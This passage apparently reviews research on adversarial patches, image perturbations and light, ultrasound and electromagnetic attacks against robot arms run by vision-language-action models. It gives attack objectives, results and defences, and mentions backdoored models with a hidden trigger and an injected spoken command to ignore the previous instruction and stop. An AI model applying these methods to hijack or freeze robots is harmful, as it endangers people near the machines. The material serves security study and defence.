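where I is the number of DoFs under attack. An NAD of 0% means that every command was correct, and 100% means that every command went to the furthest limit.

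When UADA attacked movement along the first axis, the NAD was 21%. The attack is designed to push the action to the limit furthest from the correct bin, but on average it covered only about a fifth of that distance. If the correct bin is in the middle of the range, the furthest limit is 128 bins away and the error is about 27 bins. If the correct bin is at one end, the limit is 255 bins away and the error is about 54 bins.

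Errors of that size can still spoil a task. With the 4-centimetre range from the earlier example, an error of 27 bins moves the gripper about 4 millimetres off course per action. If the errors all pointed the same way, the gripper could be 2.5 centimetres off after one second at six actions a second, enough to miss a carrot.

An average NAD of 21% could come from moderate errors in every action, or from an extreme error in one action out of five and none in the rest. The NAD does not distinguish these cases, though they would look very different to somebody standing next to the robot.

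TMA appears to have been much better than UADA at producing extreme commands. Wang and colleagues tried to make the model output 1 for the first axis, on a scale where −1 and 1 are the axis limits. On average, its commands were within 0.132 of that target, or about 17 bins. UADA therefore probably fell short more because of its objective than because of any resistance in the model. The weighted average in that objective may be part of the reason, since a patch can improve the score without changing the most probable bin.

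### Failure rates in simulation

The main tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or turning on a stove. It has four groups of ten tasks, and the researchers ran each task 50 times. They counted a run as a failure if the robot did not finish the task within a set number of steps. They pasted the patch into the image at a fixed place where it did not cover the robot or any object.

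The table gives the failure rates averaged over the four groups. UMA is a simpler attack that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, and its objective does not account for the size of the error.

| Patch | DoFs attacked | NAD | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.5% |
| Random noise | – | – | 28.3% |
| UMA | 1 | 14.1% | 99.8% |
| UMA | 1 to 3 | 11.4% | 99.5% |
| UADA | 1 | 21.0% | 99.8% |
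| UADA | 1 to 3 | 17.9% | 100% |
| UPA | 1 to 3 | 14.5% | 89.7% |
| TMA, target 0 | 1 to 3 | – | 100% |

A patch of random noise added fewer than 5 percentage points to the failure rate, so the result depends on the content of the patch and not just on the presence of an unfamiliar object in the picture. Even without a patch, the failure rate ranged from 11.6% for one group of tasks to 46.3% for LIBERO-Long, the group with the longest tasks.

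The table gives little evidence that attackers need an objective designed for robots. UMA caused more failures than UPA and almost as many as UADA, even though its errors were smaller than UPA's and about a third smaller than UADA's. UADA made the arm stray further from its path, which may matter for safety, but the failure rate was already too close to 100% to show a difference.

UPA's result is also too uncertain to justify reporting it to a tenth of a percent. In a separate comparison of weights for its two terms, the failure rate ranged from 86.5% to 93.4%. The weights that gave 93.4% had given 89.7% in the main results. This 3.7-point difference is about as large as some of the differences between weights.

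Wang and colleagues made these patches using a version of OpenVLA adapted to LIBERO-Long, then tested them on that version and three others, each adapted to a different group of tasks. An attacker may therefore not need the exact version a robot runs, only one based on the same original model. The patches had much less effect on LLaRA, a VLA model of a different design.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a separate research group, repeated the attacks in *AttackVLA* by following the published implementations. They obtained failure rates on OpenVLA of 100% for UADA, 94.15% for UPA and 100% for TMA. The results are therefore reproducible for this model in this simulator, though the two groups did not develop the attacks independently.

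### "Physical" tests without a robot

Wang and colleagues divide their main results into a "Simulation" setup and a "Physical" setup, but both sets of results come from the LIBERO simulator. The "Physical" failure rates, some of which also reach 100%, are therefore not from tests on a real robot. The project page likewise shows LIBERO tasks under both headings and presents the real-world trials separately.

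The "Physical" setup differs in where the patches came from. The researchers made them using the original OpenVLA model and BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots at work. They then pasted the patches into simulated scenes and tested them on the versions of OpenVLA adapted to LIBERO.

UADA's objective did have a clear advantage when patches were made in this way. Its patches still caused failure rates of 96.8% when attacking one axis and 100% when attacking three, while the rate for UPA fell to 70.7%. UMA also did worse than before. When it attacked the first axis, the robot failed 60.8% of the tasks in one group and 64.8% in another, compared with 98.8% and 92.6% for UADA.

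These results suggest that an attacker could make a patch from the public model and public recordings, without knowing how the owner later adapted the model or what the robot's surroundings look like. Nobody printed the patches for these tests, so the results don't show how printing, lighting or camera angles would affect them.

The NAD was higher in the "Physical" setup, at 32.6% for UADA on one axis. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety in the real recordings. They measured the NAD on the recordings and the failure rate in LIBERO, so the higher NAD does not mean the simulated arm moved more violently.

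### A hundred trials on a real arm

The robot trials used a UR10e, an industrial arm made by Universal Robots, with a gripper and one fixed webcam. The tasks included putting a carrot or an ear of corn on a plate, putting a carrot into a bowl and turning a pot upright. Over 100 trials, a UADA patch succeeded about 43% of the time.

The researchers included only tasks that the model could complete without the patch, so this figure should include few failures that would have happened anyway. It might include some, because a model that completes a task once does not always complete it again. The researchers also did not test a printed patch of random noise for comparison. With so few trials, the figure is imprecise. If the trials were independent, a result of 43 in 100 would be compatible with a true rate between about 33% and 53%.

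The drop from nearly 100% in simulation to 43% on the arm has several possible causes. The simulated patch was always flat, evenly lit and in the same place, whereas the real one was printed, lit by the room and captured by a webcam. Wang and colleagues did not test these differences separately. They stress that the patch worked without further adaptation, so an attacker who allowed for printing and lighting might do better.

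*AttackVLA* includes another test on a real arm, a Franka. Li and colleagues placed a printed TMA patch in the scene and recorded a failure rate of 42.5%. The similarity to Wang and colleagues' 43% is probably a coincidence, because the arm ran a different model and the two figures measure different things. The 42.5% includes every failure, whatever its cause. In the same series of tests, the researchers also ran versions of the model that they had trained to obey a hidden trigger, and with the trigger absent, the arm still failed 40% of its ordinary tasks. If the unaltered model was about as unreliable, the patch added very little to the failure rate.

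### A failed task and a dangerous movement

A robot arm can fail to put a carrot on a plate because it swings into somebody's face, stops, closes its gripper 2 centimetres to the left of the carrot or runs out of time. All of these count equally toward the failure rate.

The TMA results show that a robot can fail its task without moving violently. In most of these tests, the chosen value was 0, which means no movement along a given axis. The arm's range of movement along that axis shrank, and the robot failed nearly every task. Wang and colleagues also tried values halfway to the limits and at the limits. The table gives the failure rates for attacks on the first axis.

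| Chosen value | Effect on the first axis | Patches made from LIBERO | Patches made from BridgeData |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No movement | 99.5% | 68.7% |
| 0.5 | Half the largest step | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| −0.5 | Half the largest step, other direction | 87.8% | 68.8% |
| 1 | Largest step | 78.4% | 63.8% |
| −1 | Largest step, other direction | 74.2% | 58.3% |

The LIBERO patches designed to keep the arm still caused the most failures, and those designed to move it as far as possible caused the fewest, so ranking the attacks by failure rate would put the gentlest one first. The patches targeting extreme values may have caused fewer failures partly because those values were harder to produce consistently. The commands missed them by about twice as much as they missed the halfway values.

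The failure rate can also undercount successful attacks. When Wang and colleagues set rotation about the x-axis to 0, the failure rate was 67.6%, the lowest for any DoF in that setup. Picking up a bowl often requires no such rotation, so the patch could control the command completely while the robot finished its task. A run would also count as a success if the arm hit something on the way to completing its task.

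OpenVLA's bins cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its training data, so even UADA's ideal command is no larger than a big step from an ordinary demonstration. The greater danger is that the arm takes such a step in the wrong direction, or keeps taking them where a person or an object is in the way. The outcome also depends on the robot's limits on speed and force.

There is some evidence that attacks can make real arms move dangerously. Wang and colleagues observed erratic movements during successful attacks on the UR10e and considered them a serious risk to people nearby. A sequence of photographs in *AttackVLA* shows the Franka arm losing control and crashing onto a rubbish bin. But neither group reports how many of the failures involved such movements, how fast the arms moved or how hard they hit anything, so these observations aren't enough to estimate the risk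 of injury.

Results for patches would be much more informative about safety if they separated task failure from other effects on the robot's behaviour. For several attacks, Li and colleagues counted how often the arm stayed motionless throughout the trial. One attack, FreezeVLA, aims to paralyse the robot and succeeded in 95.4% of trials with OpenVLA. A motionless arm fails its task but is unlikely to strike anyone. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues altered the robot's written instructions instead of its camera image and reported three effects separately. Across six models, the attack reduced task success by 20.6%, made action sequences 55% longer and increased constraint violations by 33%.

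### Larger patches and cleaned-up images

Wang and colleagues tested TMA patches covering 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the image. Larger patches brought the model's commands closer to the chosen value and markedly raised the failure rate. A larger patch gives the attacker more pixels to adjust but is easier to notice, so the researchers used 5% in their main tests as a compromise.

Even a patch that covers 5% of the image is not especially small. OpenVLA works with images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a square patch of that size is about 50 pixels wide, more than a fifth of the image's width. If the camera looks straight down on a square metre of table, the printed patch has to be about 22 centimetres wide, though it could be smaller if it were closer to the camera.

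Wang and colleagues also tested whether cleaning up the image before it reaches the model would defeat the patch. They tried four common methods, each at several strengths:

- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail
- Bit-depth reduction, which leaves fewer shades of each colour
- Median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it
- Gaussian noise, which adds small random changes to every pixel

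The failure rate was measured with and without a patch, because a defence that ruins ordinary images is no use. The attack reportedly got past most of the defences tested.

This is not surprising, because such methods work best against changes that are too faint for a person to see and spread over a whole image, while a patch is a bold pattern in one place. The strongest blur in the tests worked on squares of 9 by 9 pixels, which would soften a pattern 50 pixels wide but leave its larger shapes in place. The attacker had also not accounted for the defences. An attacker who knew that a robot compressed or blurred its images could include that step while making the patch, as Wang and colleagues did with rotation and slant.

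The researchers propose two other defences, which they did not test. Developers could train models on scenes containing several robots, so that a shape resembling a joint would be less misleading. A robot could also use the known structure of its arm to work out where each joint must be and reject apparent joints in impossible positions.

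## Do patches work on unfamiliar and newer robot policies?

A patch that makes one robot policy (the model that chooses a robot's actions) fail usually has less effect on another. Patches transfer fairly well between models derived from the same base model, but poorly between models of different designs. Newer designs offer little protection against an attacker who has a copy of the model. Researchers with a copy have made patches that cause almost every task to fail, or that make the robot do a different task.

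### Why a patch fails on another model

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested older patches on models they were not made for, including the UADA patch, which pushes OpenVLA's commands as far as possible from their correct values. They also designed their own patch to transfer better. The table gives average failure rates in the LIBERO simulator.

| Model under attack | No patch | UADA patch | New patch |
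|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all tasks | 1.8% | 58.8% | 94.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version per group of tasks | 3.0% | 38.8% | 56.5% |
| π0 | 8.0% | 8.5% | 14.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA retrained with an improved method, and π0 ("pi-zero") is a separate model from the company Physical Intelligence. The UADA patch lost much of its effect on OpenVLA-OFT and nearly all of it on π0.

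One reason is that UADA's objective is based on the bins OpenVLA uses to encode its movements, which π0 lacks. Another is that optimisation favours anything that improves the score, including quirks of the one network the attacker has. Lu and colleagues see the UADA patches' resemblance to robot parts as a sign of this.

How well the patches transfer also depends on the training data. The attackers' copy of OpenVLA had been adapted to one group of tasks, LIBERO-Long. On the OpenVLA-OFT version adapted to the same group, the UADA patches and those from the simpler UMA attack caused failure rates of 96 to 97%. On versions adapted to other groups, the same patches caused failure rates of at most 43%.

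### Attacking the image features

These models all begin with an image encoder, a network that divides the picture into small squares and describes each with a list of numbers called features. Later parts of the model combine the features with the instruction to produce an action. An attacker who corrupts the features doesn't need to know how the model encodes its actions.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, built the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) on this idea. Let pᵢ be the features of square i without the patch, pᵢ′ its features with the patch in view, and wⱼ the features of word j in the instruction. The first part of the objective is the average, over all squares and words, of

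|cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(pᵢ′, wⱼ)|.

It is large when the patch changes how closely parts of the picture match the words. In a clean image, the squares showing a bowl might match the word "bowl", and the patch tries to break that link. The second part is

L(patch) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(cos(pᵢ, pᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, pⱼ′)/τ)],

where N is the number of squares and τ sets how sharply the score responds to differences. If each square still resembles itself far more than any other square, the fraction is close to 1 and the score close to 0. If it resembles all 256 squares equally, the score is log 256, or about 5.5. The attacker maximises a weighted sum of the two parts, with most of the weight on the second.

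An attacker using EDPA needs only partial white-box access, with the encoder's internal parameters but not those of the language model behind it. "Model-agnostic" describes the method rather than the individual patches, since Xu and colleagues made a new patch for each model.

| Model | No patch | Random noise | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25% | 47% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3% | 14% | 65% |
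| π0 | 15% | 19% | 46% |

These are also failure rates in LIBERO, averaged over its four groups of tasks. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 use a second camera on the robot's wrist, so Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. They did not test a real robot, where an attacker would have to keep each patch in the correct camera's view while the arm moved.

The EDPA patches also look like parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because the arm takes up much of nearly every training image. π0 may have resisted the patches better than OpenVLA because its original training included wrist-camera images, but the two models differ in many other ways. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) proposes a transferable patch that targets a related weakness by interfering with a model's visual perception of the robot's body.

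### How much the shared features help

Lu and colleagues gave their attacker less access than Xu and colleagues did. The attacker has one public model, called the surrogate, and knows nothing about the target's internals. For the attack to work, a patch that changes the surrogate's features must also change the target's.

They compared the features that two models gave for the same images. A single linear conversion from one set to the other explained about 65% of the variation. If the conversion were exact up to a limited error e, then

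‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − e,

where Δz is the change that the patch causes in the surrogate's features, Δg is the change in the target's, and σ is the smallest factor by which the conversion can scale any change. With σ = 0.5 and e = 2, a change of 10 in the surrogate guarantees a change of at least 3 in the target. But if the conversion erases even one kind of change, σ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. It also doesn't show that the changed features will spoil a task.

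Their method, UPA-RFAS, adds several components to this feature attack. One draws the model's attention to the patch. Another makes the patch's features resemble those of words such as "put" and "left", and differ from those of the actual instruction. A third makes faint changes to each training image that weaken the patch's effect, so that training has to produce a stronger patch.

The three additions contributed little. In one test on OpenVLA-OFT, the full method caused a failure rate of 38.5%. Removing any one of them lowered the rate by at most 2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in 400 runs. Removing the feature attack lowered the rate to about 14%.

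That test used the same kind of simulated "physical" setup as the first patch study, with patches made using the original OpenVLA and real recordings. These patches caused failure rates of about 60% on the OpenVLA-OFT version trained for all tasks and 16.5% on π0.

The π0 results are weak evidence of transfer. The new patches raised π0's failure rate by 6 to 8.5 points, but Xu and colleagues found that random noise alone raised it by about 5 points. The two studies placed their patches differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the rise may come from any unfamiliar pattern in view.

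Xu and colleagues found the same limit within a single model family. They made patches from each original model and tested them on the versions adapted to LIBERO. The failure rate was 75% for OpenVLA, 30% for OpenVLA-OFT and 24% for π0. For π0, the rate was only about 5 points higher than with random noise.

Lu and colleagues also tried their patch on a real robot, running each of three tasks three times. All nine runs failed, wherever they put the patch, but that result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 66%. In describing these trials, they don't name the robot or the model, or give a failure rate without the patch or with a random pattern. The trials suggest that a printed patch can transfer to a real robot, but they don't establish how often it does.

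### Policies that start from noise

π0 and its successor π0.5 produce actions by flow matching. Instead of choosing a bin for each number, the model starts with a series of random movements and refines the whole series in small steps.

During training, the developers mix a correct series of actions A with random noise ε:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the correct series. The direction from one to the other is A − ε, called the velocity. The network learns to predict the velocity v from the mixture and from the observation o, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. When the robot runs, the model starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps:

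A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 × v(A(τ), o).

If one number in the series should be a movement of 4 millimetres forwards and the noise starts it at 6 millimetres backwards, the correct velocity is 10. Each of the ten steps then adds 1 millimetre, which brings the number to 4.

Attacks that worked on OpenVLA did little to models of this kind, so the models seemed robust. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, cite a benchmark by Guo and colleagues that reported this result for π0. Tae and Lee argue that it reflects a weakness in the older attacks, which aimed at the final action or the image features and ignored the steps in between.

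### An attack on the first step

DRIFT aims at the velocity. Tae and Lee searched for the patch that most changes the velocity at the first of the ten steps, using the objective

L = E‖v(ε, o⁺) − v(ε, o)‖²,

where o⁺ is the observation with the patch in view. The finished patch stays in view during all ten steps, but only the first step counts in the objective. An error there changes the starting point for the second step, and so on through the series.

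Targeting more than the first step weakened the attack. The patch for the first step alone broke 99.8% of the tasks that π0 could otherwise complete, while patches for the first three and five steps broke about 78% and 80%. Tae and Lee found that early and late steps often require opposite changes to the patch, so the changes partly cancel. With a method that reduces these conflicts, the patches for three and five steps also reached 100% in a further test. Such conflicts may explain why attacks on the final action had failed, since those attacks have to work backwards through all ten steps.

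Tae and Lee put the patch at the bottom centre of the wrist camera's image, where it covers part of the gripper. The gripper hardly moves relative to that camera, so a sticker on it would stay in nearly the same place in every image. For π0, the patch was 32 pixels wide and covered about 2% of the image. They estimate that it would be 2 to 3 centimetres wide on the real gripper. For π0.5, the patch had to be twice as wide.

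The table gives the share of otherwise solvable tasks that each patch made the policy fail. All patches for π0 were 32 pixels wide except EDPA's, which was 64. All patches for π0.5 were 64 pixels wide.

| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

Tae and Lee adapted UADA to these models themselves, and its results on π0.5 varied widely around the average. In one group of tasks, three attempts gave a mean of 34.7% and a standard deviation of 46.2. One patch that made every task fail and two that made almost none fail would produce these figures. Patches that target the final action can apparently defeat π0.5, but not reliably.

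In the five runs that Tae and Lee examined closely, the patched robot closed its gripper within the first seven control steps, while the unpatched robot waited until about step 46. The patched robot's arm then kept moving, without thrashing about, but its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres. The arm could still hit something on the way, although the tests did not measure this.

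These results show that flow matching itself does not protect a robot, at least in simulation. The attacker needed full access to the model. Tae and Lee pasted the patch over the same pixels each time instead of printing it, so it did not undergo the changes in light and angle that a real sticker would. An attacker would also have to touch the robot to put a sticker on its gripper.

DRIFT transfers poorly between models. A patch made for π0 broke 8.9% of tasks on π0.5, hardly more than a random patch of the same size. A patch made for π0.5 broke 24.7% of tasks on π0. Flow-matching models may therefore share a weakness but each need their own patch to exploit it.

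### A wrong but orderly action

*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can make a robot do something specific when its model uses chain-of-thought reasoning, which means working out an intermediate plan before acting. The plan takes a different form in each of the paper's three models. InstructVLA writes out subtasks in words, MolmoAct predicts a path through the image, and GraspVLA draws a box around the object and chooses a grasp.

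They first tested how much the plan matters by giving each model an instruction for one task and a plan for another. GraspVLA carried out the planned task in 94.2% of trials and the instructed task in none. MolmoAct completed the planned task in 13% of trials and the instructed task in 16%.

To change the plan, Huang and colleagues wrote out the one that the attacker wants, r*, and searched for a patch that makes the model produce it piece by piece:

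L(plan) = −Σₜ log P(r*ₜ | r*₁, …, r*ₜ₋₁, õ, I).

Here õ is the image with the patch and I is the user's unchanged instruction. The score falls as each piece of the attacker's plan becomes more likely. A second term rewards movements that match the plan. This term was especially useful for InstructVLA, which could otherwise produce the false plan and then repeat the same movements without completing it.

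In simulation, the attack counted as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task. This happened in 75.8% of trials with GraspVLA, 48.1% with MolmoAct and 33.7% with InstructVLA. MolmoAct completed only about 50% of ordinary tasks in the same study, so it completed the attacker's task almost as often as it normally completes the user's. An attack that targeted only the robot's movements succeeded in 5.5% of trials on average.

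The patch worked almost as well when the researchers rearranged the objects. Rewording the instruction had little effect on the attack against MolmoAct in the task they tested, but it cut its success rate against InstructVLA from 67% to 25%. On a different version of each model, the success rate fell to 18% for MolmoAct and 9% for InstructVLA.

Huang and colleagues then printed patches and tested them on a real arm running GraspVLA. The user asked for a carrot, and the attacker wanted the arm to pick up a knife. When the patch lay uncovered on the table, the arm completed the attacker's task in 5 of 15 trials, and the false plan appeared at least once in 13 of them. When the patch served as a tablecloth with objects on it, the attack succeeded in 19 of 50 trials. A version disguised as an ordinary picture succeeded in 17 of 50.

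Making an arm pick up the knife when asked for a carrot is stronger evidence of control than making it fail a task, because the arm is unlikely to pick up the knife by accident. But the attacker had full access to the model and could correct the patch for the camera's angle and the printer's colours. The tasks involved only picking up and placing objects.

An attacker could also put up a readable sign, such as a printed command, that the model might follow. This exploits the model's ability to read, whereas an optimised patch can work without words and may look like a car or an abstract pattern.

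### Making the robot stop

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to make models ignore instructions and stay still. OpenVLA can output a token that means "do nothing", and some other models output one that ends a series of actions. The attack changes the image to make whichever of these tokens the model uses as likely as possible.

The attacker doesn't know what instruction the user will give, so the method alternates between two searches. One replaces words in sample instructions with synonyms that make the robot less likely to stop. The other adjusts the image until the model stops even for the reworded instructions. The attack succeeded less often on SpatialVLA (73.3%) and π0 (59.8%) than on OpenVLA. The flow-matching version of π0 outputs no tokens, so the π0 figure probably comes from a variant that does.

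FreezeVLA alters the whole image instead of adding a patch. It changes every pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255, which is very hard to see. A printed object can't make such a change, so the attacker would have to alter the image after the camera recorded it. The published tests used simulated tasks and assumed full access to the model.

An arm that swings erratically is likely to be noticed, while one that stops may seem to be waiting or finished. *FreezeVLA* notes that stopping keeps the camera's view fixed, so the altered image keeps working. Stopping is usually the safest of these outcomes for people beside an arm, but not if the robot was supposed to prevent an accident. A wrong action done smoothly is harder to detect from the movement alone, since picking up a knife looks much like picking up a carrot.

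The outcome can also depend on the strength of the attack. Huang and colleagues tested patches of different sizes on MolmoAct. With a patch covering 1.9% of the image, the robot mostly followed the user's instructions. At 2.6% it hardly moved, and with larger patches it increasingly did what the attacker wanted.

### How the attacks compare

The success rates below measure different things, so they do not rank the attacks. "Full" access means white-box access to the target model.

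| Study | Access | Target model | Tested on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Image encoder | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 | Simulation | 100%, 65% and 46% of tasks failed |
| Lu and colleagues | Surrogate only | OpenVLA-OFT | Simulation | 39–94% of tasks failed |
| Lu and colleagues | Surrogate only | π0 | Simulation | 14–17% of tasks failed |
| Lu and colleagues | Black-box | Not named | Real robot | All runs of three tasks failed |
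| Tae and Lee | Full | π0, π0.5 | Simulation | Over 99% of solvable tasks failed |
| Huang and colleagues | Full | GraspVLA, MolmoAct, InstructVLA | Simulation | Robot did the attacker's task in 76%, 48% and 34% of trials |
| Huang and colleagues | Full | GraspVLA | Real arm | Robot did the attacker's task in 33–38% of trials |
| *FreezeVLA* | Full, with changes to the whole image | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA, π0 | Simulated tasks | Attack stopped the model in 95%, 73% and 60% of cases |

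### Defences inside or around the model

Few of the published tests of defences for these models include an attacker who knows about the defence and makes new patches against it.

Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoder to give nearly the same features with and without a patch. They used patches from every stage of the attack's development and regularly restarted the attack from random colours, so that the encoder would not learn to ignore just one pattern. The failure rate fell from 100% to 66% under EDPA and from 97% to 78% under UADA, which is still too high for a usable robot. Without a patch, the failure rate rose by about 1.5 points. The retraining almost completely removed the effect of random noise. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they made new patches against the retrained encoder, so its resistance to an attacker who does this is unknown.

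Tae and Lee did test an attacker who knew about the defence, which was JPEG compression. Moderately strong compression blocked most of DRIFT's effect in three of the four groups of tasks. In one setting with compression, the original patch broke only 2% of solvable tasks, but a patch made to withstand compression broke 28.7%. Compression still helped, since the figure without it was nearly 100%. It had done much less against the larger patches in the first tests on OpenVLA, so how well it works may depend on how much a patch relies on fine detail.

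For models that plan before acting, Huang and colleagues propose checking the plan against the instruction. A separate program can locate the requested object and compare its position with GraspVLA's box or MolmoAct's path. For InstructVLA, it compares the meanings of the written subtask and the instruction. These checks rejected 87 to 93% of attacks, but also 13 to 23% of harmless plans, so a robot that checked its plan many times during a task would raise frequent false alarms. The paper's main text doesn't report any test in which the attacker also tried to fool the checker.

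*RECLAIM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and alters suspicious parts of the image before the model acts on them. It uses the model's attention and action responses to find those parts and decide how to treat them. Under UADA, it raised the task success rate from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 40.8% for an earlier method, PAD. Across four attacks, the success rate ranged from 38% to 55%. UADA was not designed to evade RECLAIM, so the result does not show how well the defence would withstand an attacker who planned for it. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) instead changes values inside the network as it runs, leaving the image and the model's parameters unchanged.

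*CertVLA* (2026) proposes a certified defence for vision-language-action models. Such a defence is meant to provide a mathematical guarantee that holds for every patch within stated limits, such as a maximum size, so knowing how it works would not help an attacker who stayed within those limits. The guarantee is less useful if the limits are unrealistic, and keeping the model's output stable does not ensure that the robot moves safely.

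## How do robot arms run by these models respond to light, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference?

Light, ultrasound or electromagnetic interference aimed at a robot arm's cameras can make it fail almost every task, even if its VLA model seemed robust in simulation. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such attacks on four models, first in the LIBERO simulator and then on a real arm. The attacker knows nothing about the model and can switch the attack on and off, unlike someone who leaves a printed patch.

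### Six attacks on cameras and two on microphones

A strong laser can saturate a camera's sensor, leaving a glare that hides the scene. A projector can add a false picture by shining it onto the scene or straight into the lens. Many cameras read an image one row at a time, so a laser that switches on and off during the reading can produce coloured stripes by lighting some rows and not others.

Electromagnetic interference can corrupt image data as it travels from the camera's sensor to the processor. Each pixel on the sensor measures only one colour, and the camera relies on the fixed pattern of these colours to reconstruct the image. If interference corrupts a row, the camera discards it and may then assign the wrong colours to the rows that follow. Lu and colleagues simulated this by setting red and blue to 2.5 times the original green value, and green to 50 less than the average of the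 original red and blue values. A grey pixel with a value of 80 in each colour becomes purple, with values of 200 red, 30 green and 200 blue.

Interference can also make the camera join parts of an image in the wrong places, which the paper calls truncation. In the medium-strength simulation, a fifth of the rows disappear, everything below them moves up to fill the gap, and the bottom fifth of the picture appears twice. A robot relying on that picture would reach for many objects in the wrong place.

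The arm takes spoken instructions, which software converts to text. Strong ultrasound can overload the microphone and drown out the instruction. Carefully varied ultrasound or laser light can instead add words that nobody spoke. Lu and colleagues added a command telling the arm to ignore the previous instruction and not move.

### How ultrasound blurs a picture

The sixth camera attack works only on cameras with image stabilisation. These cameras contain an IMU, whose gyroscope measures rotation when the camera shakes, and the stabiliser shifts the picture the opposite way. If ultrasound causes a false gyroscope reading, the stabiliser corrects for a shake that isn't happening and blurs the picture.

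For a small false rotation, the smear is about

s = fωT

pixels long, where f is the focal length in pixels, ω the false rotation rate in radians per second and T the exposure time. If the focal length is 600 pixels, the false rate is 20 degrees per second (0.35 radians) and the exposure lasts a thirtieth of a second, each point becomes a line about 7 pixels long.

A false sideways turn produces straight streaks. A false rotation about the camera's line of sight produces streaks that curve around the centre, and a false movement towards the scene produces streaks that spread out from it. To simulate the blur, Lu and colleagues replaced each pixel with the average of the pixels along such a path. For straight streaks, this amounts to

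I′(x, y) = (1/N) Σₙ I(x + n·dₓ, y + n·d_y),

where I is the original picture, N the number of pixels in the average, and dₓ and d_y the sideways and vertical distances between them.

### Results in simulation

The researchers recorded the patterns that a real laser and projector produced and blended them into the simulator's images. They based the stripes, truncation and blur on effects that earlier studies had documented. They simulated each camera attack at three strengths. The laser image, for example, made up 10% of the blend at the weakest setting and 90% at the strongest. They simulated a silenced microphone by replacing the instruction with the word "None".

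The four models were OpenVLA, its retrained version OpenVLA-OFT, the flow-matching model π0, and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs tokens. The table gives their success rates averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, with the camera attacks at their strongest.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| Laser blinding | 0% | 48% | 53% | 61% |
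| Projected light | 39% | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| Laser stripes | 6% | 83% | 76% | 78% |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 46% | 96% | 93% | 84% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 2% | 66% | 76% | 76% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 45% | 61% | 68% |
| Silenced microphone | 0% | 62% | 18% | 38% |
| Added voice command | 47% | 2% | 78% | 86% |

OpenVLA was by far the most vulnerable to the camera attacks. Strong projected light cut its success rate on the long tasks from 53.7% to 11.2%. Under the same attack, π0 still completed 97.8% of the spatial tasks, about as many as without it. Strong blur from ultrasound cut OpenVLA's success rate to zero in all four task groups, and even weak blur cut it to 10.6% or less.

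The averages don't show how much the results varied between tasks. Under strong blur, OpenVLA-OFT completed 90.8% of the spatial tasks but only 9.4% of those that involve handling different objects.

The three strength settings also don't always reflect how badly an attack damages the picture. For electromagnetic interference, a higher setting produces more stripes, but narrower ones. In two groups of tasks, OpenVLA did better with 16 stripes than with 12.

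Instructions matter less when the task is clear from the scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6% of the object tasks without instructions because each scene is used for only one task. It completed only 10.2% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks without instructions, because those tasks all share the same scene.

### Ten trials on a real arm

Lu and colleagues then attacked a Franka arm with one camera facing the tabletop and another on its gripper. The arm had to pick up a block and put it down, using models they had retrained on an hour of human-controlled demonstrations. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials.

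| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected light | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laser stripes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Silenced microphone | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Added voice command | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

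Lu and colleagues report "strong alignment" between the simulated and physical results. That is true of the microphone attacks. For example, the added command stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost completely in both settings and hardly affected π0-FAST in either. The agreement is perhaps unsurprising, since these attacks change the text of the instruction, which is the same kind of input in a simulator as on a real arm.

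For the camera attacks, results in simulation and on the arm agree less well. Under four of the six attacks, OpenVLA failed nearly every time in both settings. But in simulation it succeeded 39% of the time under projected light and 46% under electromagnetic stripes, while on the arm it never succeeded under either. The gaps were often larger for the other three models. Under projected light, π0 succeeded 91% of the time in simulation and once in ten trials on the arm. Under electromagnetic stripes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time in simulation and never on the arm.

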